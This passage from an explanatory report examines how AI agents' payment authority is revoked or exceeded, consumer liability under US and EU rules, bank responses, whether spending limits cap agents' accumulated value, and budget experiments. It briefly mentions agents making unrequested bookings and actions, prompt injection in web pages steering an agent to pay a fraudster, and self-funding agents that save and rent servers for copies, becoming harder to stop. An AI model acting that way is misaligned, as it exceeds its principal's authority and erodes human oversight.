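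Existing payment methods meet that last condition to different degrees. With an x402 payment in USDC, the coordinator can wait until the signed deadline has passed, check the public ledger, and safely reuse the money if the payment isn't there. Cards are harder because merchants can capture payments late or charge without authorisation, so a coordinator that followed Zhu and Wang's rule strictly might have to keep the price of a hotel room in quarantine for a month.

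## What happens when an agent's authority to pay is withdrawn or exceeded?

Suppose a business gives an agent a card for booking travel. On Monday the agent reserves a $300 hotel room, and the issuer authorises the payment. On Tuesday someone notices that the agent has been booking trips nobody asked for and freezes the card. The agent's next booking fails, but the hotel can still collect its $300 weeks later.

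Freezing is one of four ways to end an agent's authority to pay:

| Method | What it stops | What may still go through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | New payments after a set date | Anything before that date and, on some cards, subscriptions after it |
| Single use | New payments after the first | The first payment, even if it is a mistake, and charges that a merchant submits without authorisation |
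| Freezing | New payments until the principal lifts the freeze | Captures of payments that the issuer has already approved |
| Revocation | New payments, permanently | The same captures, and payments approved by a company that hasn't heard of the revocation |

The principal chooses an expiry date or a single-use card in advance, so these limits work even if nobody is watching the agent. Freezing and revocation take effect only after somebody notices a problem, and the agent can make many payments before then. Freezing is the better response to a suspicion because the principal can lift it if the payments turn out to be legitimate, but a stolen credential needs to be revoked.

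### Payments already under way

Freezing a Stripe card doesn't stop captures, so the business can avoid paying for the room only by persuading the hotel to cancel the booking. If the hotel charges the card and later refunds it, the refund arrives as a separate transaction. Stripe tries to match refunds to the original authorisations but warns that the matching is inexact, so it may link a refund to an unrelated purchase or to none. A business that adds refunds back to an agent's budget should check them against its own booking records.

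Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* gives four reasons for deactivating a token: it has reached its maximum, it has expired, the seller has resolved it, or the company that issued it has revoked it. A seller can't start a payment with a revoked token, but the document doesn't define what revocation does to a payment that has been authorised but not captured. It does show that Stripe records when a token was deactivated, so the issuing company can check whether the captured amount rises after that.

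A signed mandate is hard to withdraw because the agent already holds it. Suppose the principal signs a $200 mandate for October and changes their mind on the 10th. The signature is still valid, the next order is within the budget, and the mandate hasn't expired. A company that checks only those facts will approve the order, even though the signature proves only that the principal agreed on the day they signed.

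To stop payments, the principal has to reach whoever approves them. If the mandate allows only one card, they can ask the company that provides it to refuse further orders or cancel the card. If it also allows a bank account, they have to tell the bank as well. Telling the agent to delete the mandate does not protect against a thief who has copied both the mandate and the agent's key.

With stablecoins, the principal can cancel an agent's allowance, and the contract will reject later transfers. A transfer already recorded on the ledger is final, so the principal gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. There may also be a short interval between the agent signing a payment and the seller settling it. During that interval, the principal could make the payment fail by emptying the wallet, provided the ledger records the withdrawal first.

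### Short lifetimes and revocation lists

A principal can limit the damage from a stolen mandate by making it expire quickly. The alternative is a revocation list, a published list of cancelled credentials that each company checks before it approves a payment.

Let *R* be the amount left in the budget, *c* the ceiling on each payment, *n* the number of payments a thief can make in an hour, and *t* the number of hours for which the mandate keeps working. If the checker keeps an accurate total, the thief can take at most

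min(*R*, *c* × *n* × *t*).

A thief using a mandate with $200 left, a $20 limit per payment and a limit of six payments an hour can take up to $120 if the mandate expires in an hour, or the whole $200 if it expires in 30 days. If the checker downloads a revocation list every ten minutes, the thief can take about $20 more after the principal reports the theft.

But the list offers no protection until the principal reports the theft. If nobody notices the theft for a week, the thief can spend the $200 before the mandate is listed, whereas a one-hour mandate would have expired on the first day.

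Short lifetimes are inconvenient for agents that work for weeks. Continuous authority for 30 days would require 720 one-hour mandates. Few people would confirm each one, and if software renews them automatically, a compromised agent can keep getting new ones until somebody turns the renewals off. With revocation lists, a checker that can't download the latest version must either refuse legitimate purchases or risk accepting a cancelled mandate.

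A short time limit on the agent's authority to pay is probably enough for a single purchase, but for a month of office supplies, the principal also needs a quick way to cancel it.

### The wrong purchase within the limit

Suppose an agent uses its principal's credit card to buy the wrong microphone for $140 from a permitted shop, and the shop sends what the agent ordered.

In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes both with official comments on interpreting them. Under either, the principal would struggle to call this payment unauthorised, because they gave the agent a card and asked it to buy a microphone.

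According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, credit card holders who can't settle a dispute with a merchant can also raise the claim against the card issuer. They must first have tried in good faith to resolve it with the merchant. In general, the purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State or other law determines where an online purchase took place. Cardholders can claim no more than they still owe on the purchase, so paying the bill before complaining reduces what they can claim.

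This would help if the microphone arrived broken, but probably not if the agent ordered the wrong one. The regulation preserves only claims the consumer already has against the merchant, and in that case the merchant did nothing wrong. The principal is likely to bear the loss unless the shop accepts returns. A business has even less protection, since this right applies only to consumer purchases.

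### The purchase that exceeds the agent's instructions

Suppose the principal tells the agent to spend no more than $150 but gives it a debit card with a $1,000 limit. The agent spends $400.

The closest rule in Regulation E covers people who are given access to someone else's account. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Regulation Z has a similar comment for credit cards. If courts apply these comments to agents, telling an agent to stay under $150 won't protect the consumer from liability for a larger payment, whereas a $150 limit on the card would have blocked it. According to the CFPB, Regulation E covers cards, codes and any other means of access to an account, which would seem to include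 a banking password typed into an agent.

How Regulation E applies to AI agents is untested. The text that Lexaris reproduces defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could decide that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent. Or it could treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, like a browser that fills in a form, and decide that the consumer made the payment. The consumer would bear the $400 loss under either reading.

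Once the consumer tells the bank to stop the agent, it matters more whether the agent's company is the "person" with authority to pay or the agent is merely a tool. If the company is the "person", the consumer isn't liable for payments made after that notice. If the agent is a tool, there is no other person whose authority the notice could end.

Whether an agent's authority is withdrawn or exceeded, the consumer should tell the bank, because disconnecting the agent in an app may not count as notice. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can notify the issuer in person, by telephone or in writing. Notice takes effect once the cardholder has taken the steps reasonably required to inform the issuer, even if no particular employee receives it. The cardholder's liability can therefore end before the issuer's computers stop accepting the card.

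These regulations deal with the consumer and the bank, so a claim against the agent's company would have to be based on its terms of service or on other law. Most respondents in SEON's survey, however, thought that company should pay.

### When an attacker steers the agent

Instructions hidden in a web page could trick an agent into paying $140 to a fraudster who never sees the card number.

Regulation E's comment on fraud covers someone who obtained the card or code from the consumer by fraud or robbery, and the fraudster in this example obtained neither. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A credit card holder therefore seems to have a better argument than a debit card holder that the payment was unauthorised, though this too is untested.

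If the argument succeeds, Regulation Z limits the cardholder's loss to $50 or the amount taken before they notify the issuer, whichever is less. The cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, because the issuer has no means of identifying the user.

The issuer could reply that the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's own conduct led others to believe the agent could use the card. The definition of unauthorised use excludes such cases, and state or other law decides whether apparent authority exists. A US appeals court considered this question in a case reported by FindLaw, in which an employee named Moore misused her company's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had no actual or implied authority, so the dispute was over apparent authority. An agent with a token that the cardholder registered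 would look at least as legitimate to a shop as Moore did.

Companies may have less protection, because Regulation Z lets an issuer and an organisation agree on different liability terms if the issuer provides ten or more cards for employees. A company could easily give cards to ten agents, but it is uncertain whether those cards would count towards the ten, because agents aren't employees.

### Consent under EU law

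Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment made without the payer's consent is unauthorised. The payer and the bank agree in advance on how the payer gives consent, and they can also agree on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument.

If the bank accepts a signed mandate as consent, a €140 purchase under a €150 mandate is authorised even if the agent bought the wrong microphone. If the agent spends €400 instead, the payer can argue that they never consented, and the bank would then generally have to refund the money by the end of the next business day. To dispute the claim, the bank would have to prove that the payer consented, and a record that the agent used the right credential wouldn't necessarily be enough. EU consumers may therefore be better protected than Americans when an agent exceeds its mandate.

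The bank could respond that the payer was grossly negligent, which, if established, would make the payer liable for the whole loss. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe. The bank's argument would be stronger against someone who gave an agent their banking password than against someone who used a token the bank had approved. A payer who was neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent loses at most €50 if someone steals or misuses the payment instrument, and is not liable for losses that occur after they notify the bank. How these rules apply to an agent's mistake is untested.

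A payer can withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable. If the consent covered a series of payments, withdrawing it makes later ones unauthorised. The payer could therefore stop next week's booking but probably not Monday's hotel charge.

PSD2 also lets a payer claim a full refund within eight weeks if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. The payer's previous spending helps determine what they could have expected. When an agent makes the purchases, a bank might have to decide whether to consider the person's spending habits or the agent's.

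Another rule makes it hard for agents to buy on their own. Under Article 97 of the directive, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the bank must verify the payer's identity for an online payment and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. A principal who asks an agent to buy headphones next week can't yet name either. The directive allows exemptions based on the risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs and the channel used, so an agent's purchase would need an exemption or the principal's approval at checkout.

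The EU is close to replacing PSD2 with a directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic committee then approved its recommendations on the regulation by 45 votes to two. Parliament has provisionally scheduled the final vote for 14 December, and the main refund rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

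Two changes would help people who use agents. Banks would have to let customers set their own transaction limits, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*. They would also have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given outside companies through open banking, which lets customers share access to their accounts.

The reform also gives consumers a right to a refund if someone impersonating their bank deceives them. This right does not cover investment or romance scams. It isn't clear whether it would apply if the fraudster deceived the consumer's agent instead.

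### How networks and banks have responded

Visa plans to handle disputes over agents' purchases much as it handles other disputes. Forestell, its product chief, told the Associated Press that Visa would consider whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The Los Angeles Times reported that he acknowledged a harder case, in which the consumer and the merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle". The wrong microphone seems to be such a case. Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems, but he didn't say who would pay when one occurred.

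*American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the company promised in April 2026 to protect customers from erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. When asked about the cost, Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more business to the network. The promise may also cost the company little for now, because agents seem to make few purchases. Gebb joked that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual transactions.

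Meta's agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. It is unclear from that description whether the cover includes an undamaged product that the agent chose by mistake.

Some banks block agents. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase confirmed that it didn't let outside agents operate retail customers' accounts, though they could read some data through approved connections. It also warned that customers who authorise such agents should understand the risks, including a possible transfer of liability, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The warning is consistent with the US comments on exceeded authority, under which a customer who shares access may bear the loss.

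According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, reports that month described agents attempting actions their users hadn't requested, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. A banking source cautioned that banks can't automatically call an agent's activity unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers gave them the card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission, according to PYMNTS. Citigroup therefore accepts some purchases by agents even though it doesn't let them log in to customers' accounts. An agent's purchase on a JPMorgan card could fail even if it is within a $150 limit that the principal set.

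One-time cards from Stripe's Link wallet can get around the block because the shop receives a new card number instead of the customer's. Cross River, a US banking infrastructure provider, supports these cards, according to The Paypers. PYMNTS reports that purchases with them go through, but merchants complain that the cards count as commercial and cost more to accept.

Bank of America is still working out who should be liable for payments that an AI agent authorises, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that it was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account.

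## Can a spending limit cap the value that agents accumulate?

An agent that earns money may have other agents as customers. It might sell price histories to a hundred shopping agents at ten cents each, then use some of the $10 to hire a translation agent. If many agents do this, they form an agent economy, a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People might set spending limits to try to keep too much wealth from building up in that economy.

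*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this a "sandbox economy". It classifies such economies by whether they were designed or arose on their own, and by their permeability, meaning how much events in the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A game in which agents trade play money has almost no permeability. If agents buy and sell in dollars on the same markets as people, permeability is close to its maximum, and the agent economy is not really separate from the human one.

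Tomašev and colleagues consider a completely sealed economy useless but expect a large, permeable one to emerge by accident unless people intervene. No single company can prevent that, because permeability results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to a market.

### Why keep the value inside small?

One fear is that a crash in the agents' markets could spread to the wider economy. Automated trading is the usual explanation for the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe fall in share prices. Agents could set off a similar crash before people could step in, and in a permeable economy their principals would bear the losses. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends partly on the share of economic activity that passes through the agents' markets. If agents hold $1 million in total, a crash that wipes out all of it costs their principals $1 million, but the damage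 could be greater if someone has borrowed against those holdings or relies on the agents' services.

Wealth might also concentrate. Early studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite found that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. Those users could spend the gains on still better agents and win even more. A ceiling on what one owner's agents may hold would slow that cycle, but it wouldn't make the negotiations fairer.

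Savings may also make an agent harder to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that pays for its own computing. It breaks even when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, renting servers, using outside tools, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. If it earns less, it depends on a sponsor. It can save any surplus for bad weeks and eventually rent servers for copies of itself.

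An agent wouldn't need much money to pay its own running costs. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. Those figures describe different systems, and Qu and colleagues see only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Still, they suggest that a balance cap intended to prevent self-funding would have to be in the hundreds of dollars rather than the millions.

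Keeping agents poor also has a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues hope that agents will speed up science by paying one another for data, tools and computing, and an agent needs working capital for that. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that financial systems for agents are valuable because they widen the range of actions that people can safely delegate. A very low ceiling would narrow that range.

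### What a spending limit does to a balance

For any wallet over any period,

closing balance = opening balance + receipts − payments.

A spending limit bounds only the last term, spending, which is subtracted. A lower limit therefore makes the agent keep more of its income.

Suppose an agent starts with nothing, earns $40 a day and may spend $25. Its balance grows by at least $15 a day, or $1,500 in 100 days. If its principal becomes nervous and cuts the limit to $10, the balance grows faster:

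| Daily spending limit | Balance after 100 days if the agent spends all it may | Balance after 100 days if it spends nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| $10 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Without a limit, the agent could spend its whole $40 every day and finish with nothing. The limit therefore sets a minimum for the balance but doesn't cap how much the agent can accumulate.

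The table's figures apply only if the principal takes nothing out, the agent holds dollars or something equally stable, and its income doesn't depend on what it spends. Often its income does depend on its spending, and then a tighter limit slows accumulation. If the agent has to buy $20 of data to earn its $40, it gains $20 a day under the $25 limit. Under a $10 limit, it can buy only half the data and presumably makes half the sales, so it gains $10 a day.

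A fixed limit also makes growth linear instead of compounding, though the balance still has no ceiling. Suppose an agent has $100 and each day buys data that it resells at a 2% profit. If it reinvests everything, it has $724 after 100 days. If it may spend only $25 a day, it makes 50 cents a day and has $150 after 100 days.

This advantage disappears if the limit is a share of what the agent holds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the example of a portfolio-managing agent that may trade up to 25% of the portfolio's value each day. For the data reseller, a 25% limit would start at the same $25 a day and rise with the balance. After 100 days the agent would have $165, only slightly more than under the fixed limit. After 1,000 days it would have about $14,700, compared with $600.

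The accounting changes again for the agent economy as a whole, because one agent's payment is another agent's receipt. When you add up all the wallets, those payments cancel out:

money that agents hold at the end = money they held at the start + money from people − money to people.

Only money coming from people can increase the total that agents hold, so a limit on what agents pay one another has no direct effect on it. A limit on what agents pay people keeps money in the agent economy. Ordinary budgets on principals' cards do restrict the money coming in. If a million people each let an agent spend up to $200 a month from their card, no more than $200 million a month can enter the agent economy this way. But these budgets restrict only the rate at which money enters, so the total keeps rising if little of it leaves.

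### Where a limit does contain value

An agent that pays from its principal's card holds no money, but it can still accumulate value in what it buys. With a $150 monthly budget, it could buy $150 of prepaid computing credits every month, leave them unused, and have $1,800 of them after a year. The budget limits what the agent spends on such assets, but not what they are later worth. A domain name that cost $12 might sell for $5,000, and the buyer could pay into a wallet that the card's limit doesn't cover.

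A prepaid wallet without income can't hold more than its principal has loaded. If the principal loads $20 once, the balance can only fall, even without a spending limit. Automatic top-ups weaken this protection. A wallet that reloads $20 whenever it runs low never holds much at once, but the agent can turn each $20 into credits, and the total has no ceiling unless the top-ups have their own budget.

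It is also hard to guarantee that a stablecoin wallet has no income, because payments from agents unknown to the principal and refunds both count as receipts.

Agents can save without using money. One agent might translate documents for another today in return for a promise of $500 worth of work next month. Neither has spent money, so no spending limit applies, but the first agent now has a claim on the second agent's work.

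A limit can also apply to payments that leave the agent economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currencies, which would partly insulate the human economy from rapid trading among agents. People could exchange these currencies for ordinary money, perhaps with some human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss community currencies, which towns, companies or citizens' groups issue for particular purposes. They cite one set of design principles that prohibits exchanging such a currency for ordinary money, and a milder version that allows exchange up to a low limit.

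Suppose a platform issues 40 credits a day to each of 1,000 agents for useful work, and lets each agent convert five of them into dollars at one to one. At most $5,000 a day can reach the human economy through the exchange, which would give people time to respond to a theft or a crash. But the agents can still accumulate the other 35,000 credits each day, or 3.5 million in 100 days. Cashing those out at the permitted rate would take another 700 days, even if the platform issued no more. The agents' owners might count the credits as savings anyway, so a collapse in the currency would hurt them even if those credits had never been converted into dollars.

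An agent economy can affect the human economy without any payment between the two. An owner could sell a wallet's secret key for dollars, giving the buyer control of the credits while they stay in the wallet. A company could also lay off staff because agents do the same work for less. Tomašev and colleagues count such job losses among the main risks of a permeable economy. A conversion limit reduces the flow of money between the two economies but does little to prevent job losses.

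### One owner with many wallets

If each of *N* agents has a spending limit of *L*, together they can spend *N* × *L*. Splitting one budget among a group of helper agents keeps the group's total within that budget, but the owner can start another group with a new budget. A balance cap on each wallet likewise doesn't limit the total held across many wallets.

Ownership of agents is already concentrated, at least in public registries. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents that entered one such registry on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners had 51.4% of the agents. The largest owner had 779 agents, so a limit of $25 a day for each agent would let that owner spend $19,475 a day. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the top 1% of owner wallets on Ethereum held 58.5% of the registered agents.

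These counts are only a rough guide to who controls what. One person can have several wallets, and a platform can hold registrations for many customers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* cites Olas, whose shared contract holds 605 registrations linked to separate services. Registration also doesn't show that an agent has any money.

Ling and colleagues traced an operator on the x402 payment protocol that put in $10,000 and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. A $50 balance cap on each wallet would have allowed all of those deposits.

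Applying a limit to each person rather than each wallet requires knowing which wallets belong to the same person. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account corresponds to a unique human being, to stop one person from claiming many people's shares of a common resource. The same credential could help total the value accumulated for each principal. Companies would need a different test, because one company can own many others.

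### How much agents hold now

Nobody seems to have published figures for the balances of ordinary agent wallets. Ling et al. and Jin et al. measured payments, which can add up to far more than the money in the wallets because the same money can be paid repeatedly. In the 337-wallet example, the operator's collecting wallet received $415,765 through 31.6 million payments, about 42 times the $10,000 that the operator had put in. It sent $408,848 straight back to the wallet that had funded the others.

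Payments sometimes show how little a seller can have saved, because a wallet that starts empty can't hold more than it has received. Ling and colleagues found 624 sellers in x402's public catalogue that had ever been paid on Base. Their median lifetime revenue was $3.96, and only 97 had earned at least $100. The study also found that 20.4% of payments ended with recipients that never made an x402 payment themselves, but this doesn't show whether those recipients saved the money or moved it out by ordinary transfer.

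The only measured balances come from an unusual group of agents. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied cryptocurrency projects that present themselves as AI investors or advisers. For five of them, the study gives the funds under management on 30 November 2025:

| Project | What it does | Funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXBT | Gives trading advice on social media | $3,393 |
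| Truth Terminal | Posts trading signals | $17,485 |
| Alpha Arena | Lets language models trade in a public contest | $42,400 |
| ai16z / Eliza | Trades with a pooled fund | $138,957 |
| Giza | Manages customers' savings through 30,000 agents | $6,888,486 |

Giza's total averages about $230 per agent, and the money belongs to Giza's customers. Alpha Arena's money came from its operator. These sums are mostly money that people gave agents to manage, so they are weak evidence of what agents earn and keep.

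It is also unclear how much the agents control the money. Yu and colleagues could see trades on public ledgers but couldn't tell whether software had started them or a person had signed them. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, and the third works at the blockchain company Ava Labs. Their affiliations probably matter less than the small sample, since the findings are unflattering to the industry.

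Eliza's treasury held $22.96 million at its peak, more than 160 times its value in November 2025. Every treasury whose holdings Yu and colleagues examined had among its main positions at least one obscure token with a total market value under $10 million. For such holdings, the balance equation needs an extra term for price changes. An agent could exceed a balance cap overnight without receiving anything, then fall below it the next day.

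A cap on the wallet could also miss most of the value connected with an agent. Axelrod, a trading agent, has its own token, which investors buy and sell. The tokens were worth a total of $22.7 million at their peak, but Axelrod's treasury never held more than $2,244 in the period studied. A $3,000 balance cap would have had no effect on Axelrod, and investors could still have lost millions.

### What a real cap would need

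To cap accumulation, a system needs a balance cap and probably a limit on receipts, so that an agent can't take in a large sum between checks. It has to add up holdings for each principal and cover every route by which an agent can be paid. Someone other than the agent and its owner must also control increases, since otherwise the owner can lift the cap as soon as it bites. Existing products have features that resemble parts of this:

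| Requirement | Nearest existing feature | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance cap | A user loads only $20 into an AgentCore wallet | The wallet can receive more |
| Limit on receipts | Stripe's Shared Payment Token caps what one seller can collect from one buyer | The seller's total from all buyers |
| Total per principal | Stripe's cardholder limit covers several cards | Receipts, holdings and cards from other companies |
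| Every payment route | Dakota checks all payments on its platform at one point | Payments on other platforms |
| Control over increases | AWS separates the role that opens sessions from the role that pays | The developer can still assign larger budgets |

All of these features were designed to control spending. Mastercard's description of Agent Pay for Machines covers the buyer's spending limit but mentions no limit on how much a supplier's agent may receive or hold. Another provider may well have a balance cap in its account terms, but the controls these companies advertise are on spending.

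Research has the same emphasis. The wallet rules that Zhang and colleagues classify restrict what an agent may do or pay, not what it may receive or hold. Gong recommends spending caps, time limits, asset restrictions, lists of approved recipients and revocation. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests rules that would support accumulation instead, under which a wallet could keep a minimum reserve and reinvest its surplus automatically. Reinvestment would lower the cash balance but give the agent more capacity to earn.

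A balance cap is also harder to build for a stablecoin wallet than for a bank account. A bank can reject a deposit that would take an account above $200. A stablecoin wallet generally can't block an incoming transfer, so the cap has to move any excess out afterwards, usually to the principal. That transfer is an outgoing payment. If the agent earns $40 a day and has a $25 spending limit, the limit must exempt transfers to the principal, or the excess will get stuck in the wallet.

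Qu and colleagues describe something close to this, which they call a dual-wallet or taxation model. An agent keeps a private wallet for its own costs and shares a second one with its developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the agent transfers a fraction of the surplus to the shared wallet. Whether this caps the private balance depends on what counts as surplus. Suppose the threshold is $200, the fraction is one half and the agent saves $15 a day. If it transfers half of everything above $200 each day, its private balance settles at about $215. If it transfers only half of each day's new savings, the balance keeps growing by $7.50 a day. Qu and colleagues present the model as a way for developers to profit from agents that copy themselves. The agent makes the transfers itself, so nothing outside it enforces the threshold.

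An agent currency could instead discourage saving. The community-currency principles that Tomašev and colleagues cite include keeping money in circulation to prevent hoarding. For example, unspent credits could lose 1% of their value each day. The balance of an agent that saves 15 credits a day would then level off near 1,500, where the daily loss would equal the amount saved. This ceiling would depend on income, and nobody would have to set a limit for each wallet. But the daily loss would also push agents to buy things they don't need, or to store value in goods and promises.

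### Would payment companies enforce a cap?

Payment companies already have much of what they would need to cap the value an agent accumulates. Card networks can connect a credential to a cardholder and decline a payment before the money moves. Any company can build on x402, but most of its payments go through a few intermediaries called facilitators. Ling and colleagues found that the largest facilitator handled 63.5% of x402 payments on Base, and the largest on the Solana blockchain handled 67.7%. If those two companies refused payments to wallets above a cap, the cap would apply to most x402 sellers.

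Facilitators' pricing already seems to affect behaviour. The dominant facilitator on Base introduced a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, and the largest sustained fall in x402 payments began the same day. Some operators were shutting down their wallets around then, so Ling and colleagues don't attribute the whole fall to the fee.

The same episode shows why a payment company might hesitate to limit an agent's receipts. A company that charges per payment loses revenue when payments stop. At Stripe's standard US online rate, which Jin and colleagues cite, a seller pays $1.46 on a $40 sale, so an agent that makes one such sale a day brings in $146 of fees over 100 days. Yu and colleagues similarly complain that platforms for trading agents earn fees on volume whether or not users make money. Payment companies also tend to let customers decide on limits. Stripe, for example, will remove its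 default card limits for a business that asks.

This conflict of interest applies more to some limits than to others. A company that earns from volume has reason to oppose limits on payments and receipts. It has less reason to oppose a balance cap, because an agent that can't save has to spend its money or send it back to its principal. Stablecoin issuers, by contrast, typically earn interest on the reserves behind their coins, so they benefit when agents hold more.

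Competition is a bigger obstacle. If one company caps agents' balances, owners who dislike the cap can move to another company or to a wallet whose key they hold themselves. Gong notes that decentralised finance, the trading and lending that runs on blockchain programs, already lets software-controlled wallets take part without an account in a person's name. Tomašev and colleagues describe changing permeability as a collective action problem for much the same reason, since many parties have to act together.

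Governments could require companies to act together. Tomašev and colleagues mention outlawing trade with unregistered agents, and propose automated overseers that could place temporary holds on accounts and pass difficult cases to people. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal duties to an agent's assets so that a court could freeze or seize them. Neither paper proposes a specific balance cap, but enforcing one would require measures like these. Qu and colleagues also warn that a blockchain's own rules provide no way to disable a cryptographic wallet, and that some developers would ignore the law.

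A cap across the whole agent economy therefore looks unlikely unless regulators require one, and even then some value would escape it. A principal can limit a single agent much more easily, by having customers pay into an account that the agent can't draw on and giving the agent a separate wallet with a fixed weekly allowance. The agent that earns $40 a day would then hold only its unspent allowances, and the principal would keep the rest.

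## What does a hard budget do to an agent's success on a task?

A hard budget makes an agent cheaper to run but stops some tasks that the agent would have finished with a larger budget. Most experiments on this trade-off limit an agent's use of its own model, measured in text tokens, steps or dollars of computing. None of the experiments discussed here compares how well agents do under different spending limits for goods or services.

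Results on budgets for model use probably apply best to repeated small purchases, such as paying ten cents per request for data without knowing how many requests the task will take. They apply poorly to a single purchase. If the cheapest suitable headphones cost $139, a $150 limit is enough and a $130 limit isn't, however well the agent works. An agent also keeps running after a declined payment, so it can try a cheaper shop or ask its principal for more money, whereas an agent that reaches a hard cap on tokens can't report what it has found.

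Running out of budget partway through a set of purchases can be worse than running out partway through reasoning. An agent with $600 for a trip might buy a $400 nonrefundable flight and then find no hotel under $250. It has stayed within budget, but the principal has paid $400 for a trip that can't go ahead.

### Short program repairs under a cap

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of a cap. The researchers gave a model a short faulty program and asked for a complete corrected version. Software ran hidden tests on each reply and reported only how many had passed, and the model could then try again. The researchers made 5,835 runs in all, using two open models that anyone can download.

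The main comparison used the larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 136 tasks. The model ran each task four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In the uncapped conditions, a run could use up to 40,000 tokens, a limit not stated in the prompt.

| Condition | Runs solved | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap, no sentence about a budget | 73.5% | 13,720 |
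| No cap, but the prompt states a budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, and the prompt states it | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The silent cap cut success by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.4 to 25.0 points. It also cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth.

Most of that saving came from runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap, 144 of the 544 runs failed, and 136 of those ran until they reached the 40,000-token ceiling. Those 136 runs must have used the great majority of the 5.5 million tokens used by all the uncapped runs. The silent cap stopped 253 runs. If about 144 of these would have failed anyway, the other 109 or so would have succeeded with more tokens.

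The uncapped runs solved 109 more tasks than the capped ones but used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 for each additional solved task. That is about 40 times the number of tokens used per solved task under the cap. Whether the extra successes justify the extra tokens depends on the task. A company might accept a cap if it has thousands of minor faults to repair and can leave some for a person, but probably not if it has one urgent fault.

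Success also depended on the size of the cap. On a separate set of 18 tasks, Nabi and colleagues allowed enough tokens for one, two or four attempts, and success rose from 63.0% to 70.8% to 82.4%. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded in 11.1% of its runs without a cap but in none with one, even when the cap allowed four attempts. All 108 of its capped runs ran out of tokens.

Caps also made the results less repeatable. The same task more often succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and the variance was about 1.5 times as high as without caps. Part of this increase occurs because pass/fail results vary more when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 75%.

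### Why telling the agent about its budget needed a placebo

Nabi and colleagues expected that telling an agent how much it may spend would help, because people who know their target and can follow their progress tend to work towards it.

The model solved the task in 53.5% of runs when the prompt didn't mention the cap and 57.9% when it did, a gain of 4.4 points that is unlikely to be chance. But the gain may not come from knowing the budget. Stating the cap also makes the prompt a sentence longer, and language models can react to small prompt changes that have nothing to do with the task.

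To separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of adding a sentence, Nabi and colleagues tested a placebo. They kept the same cap but replaced the budget sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, in which they told the model that its task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. The placebo raised success by 7.2 points. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget lowered success by 2.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. The apparent benefit of knowing the budget therefore came from adding a sentence.

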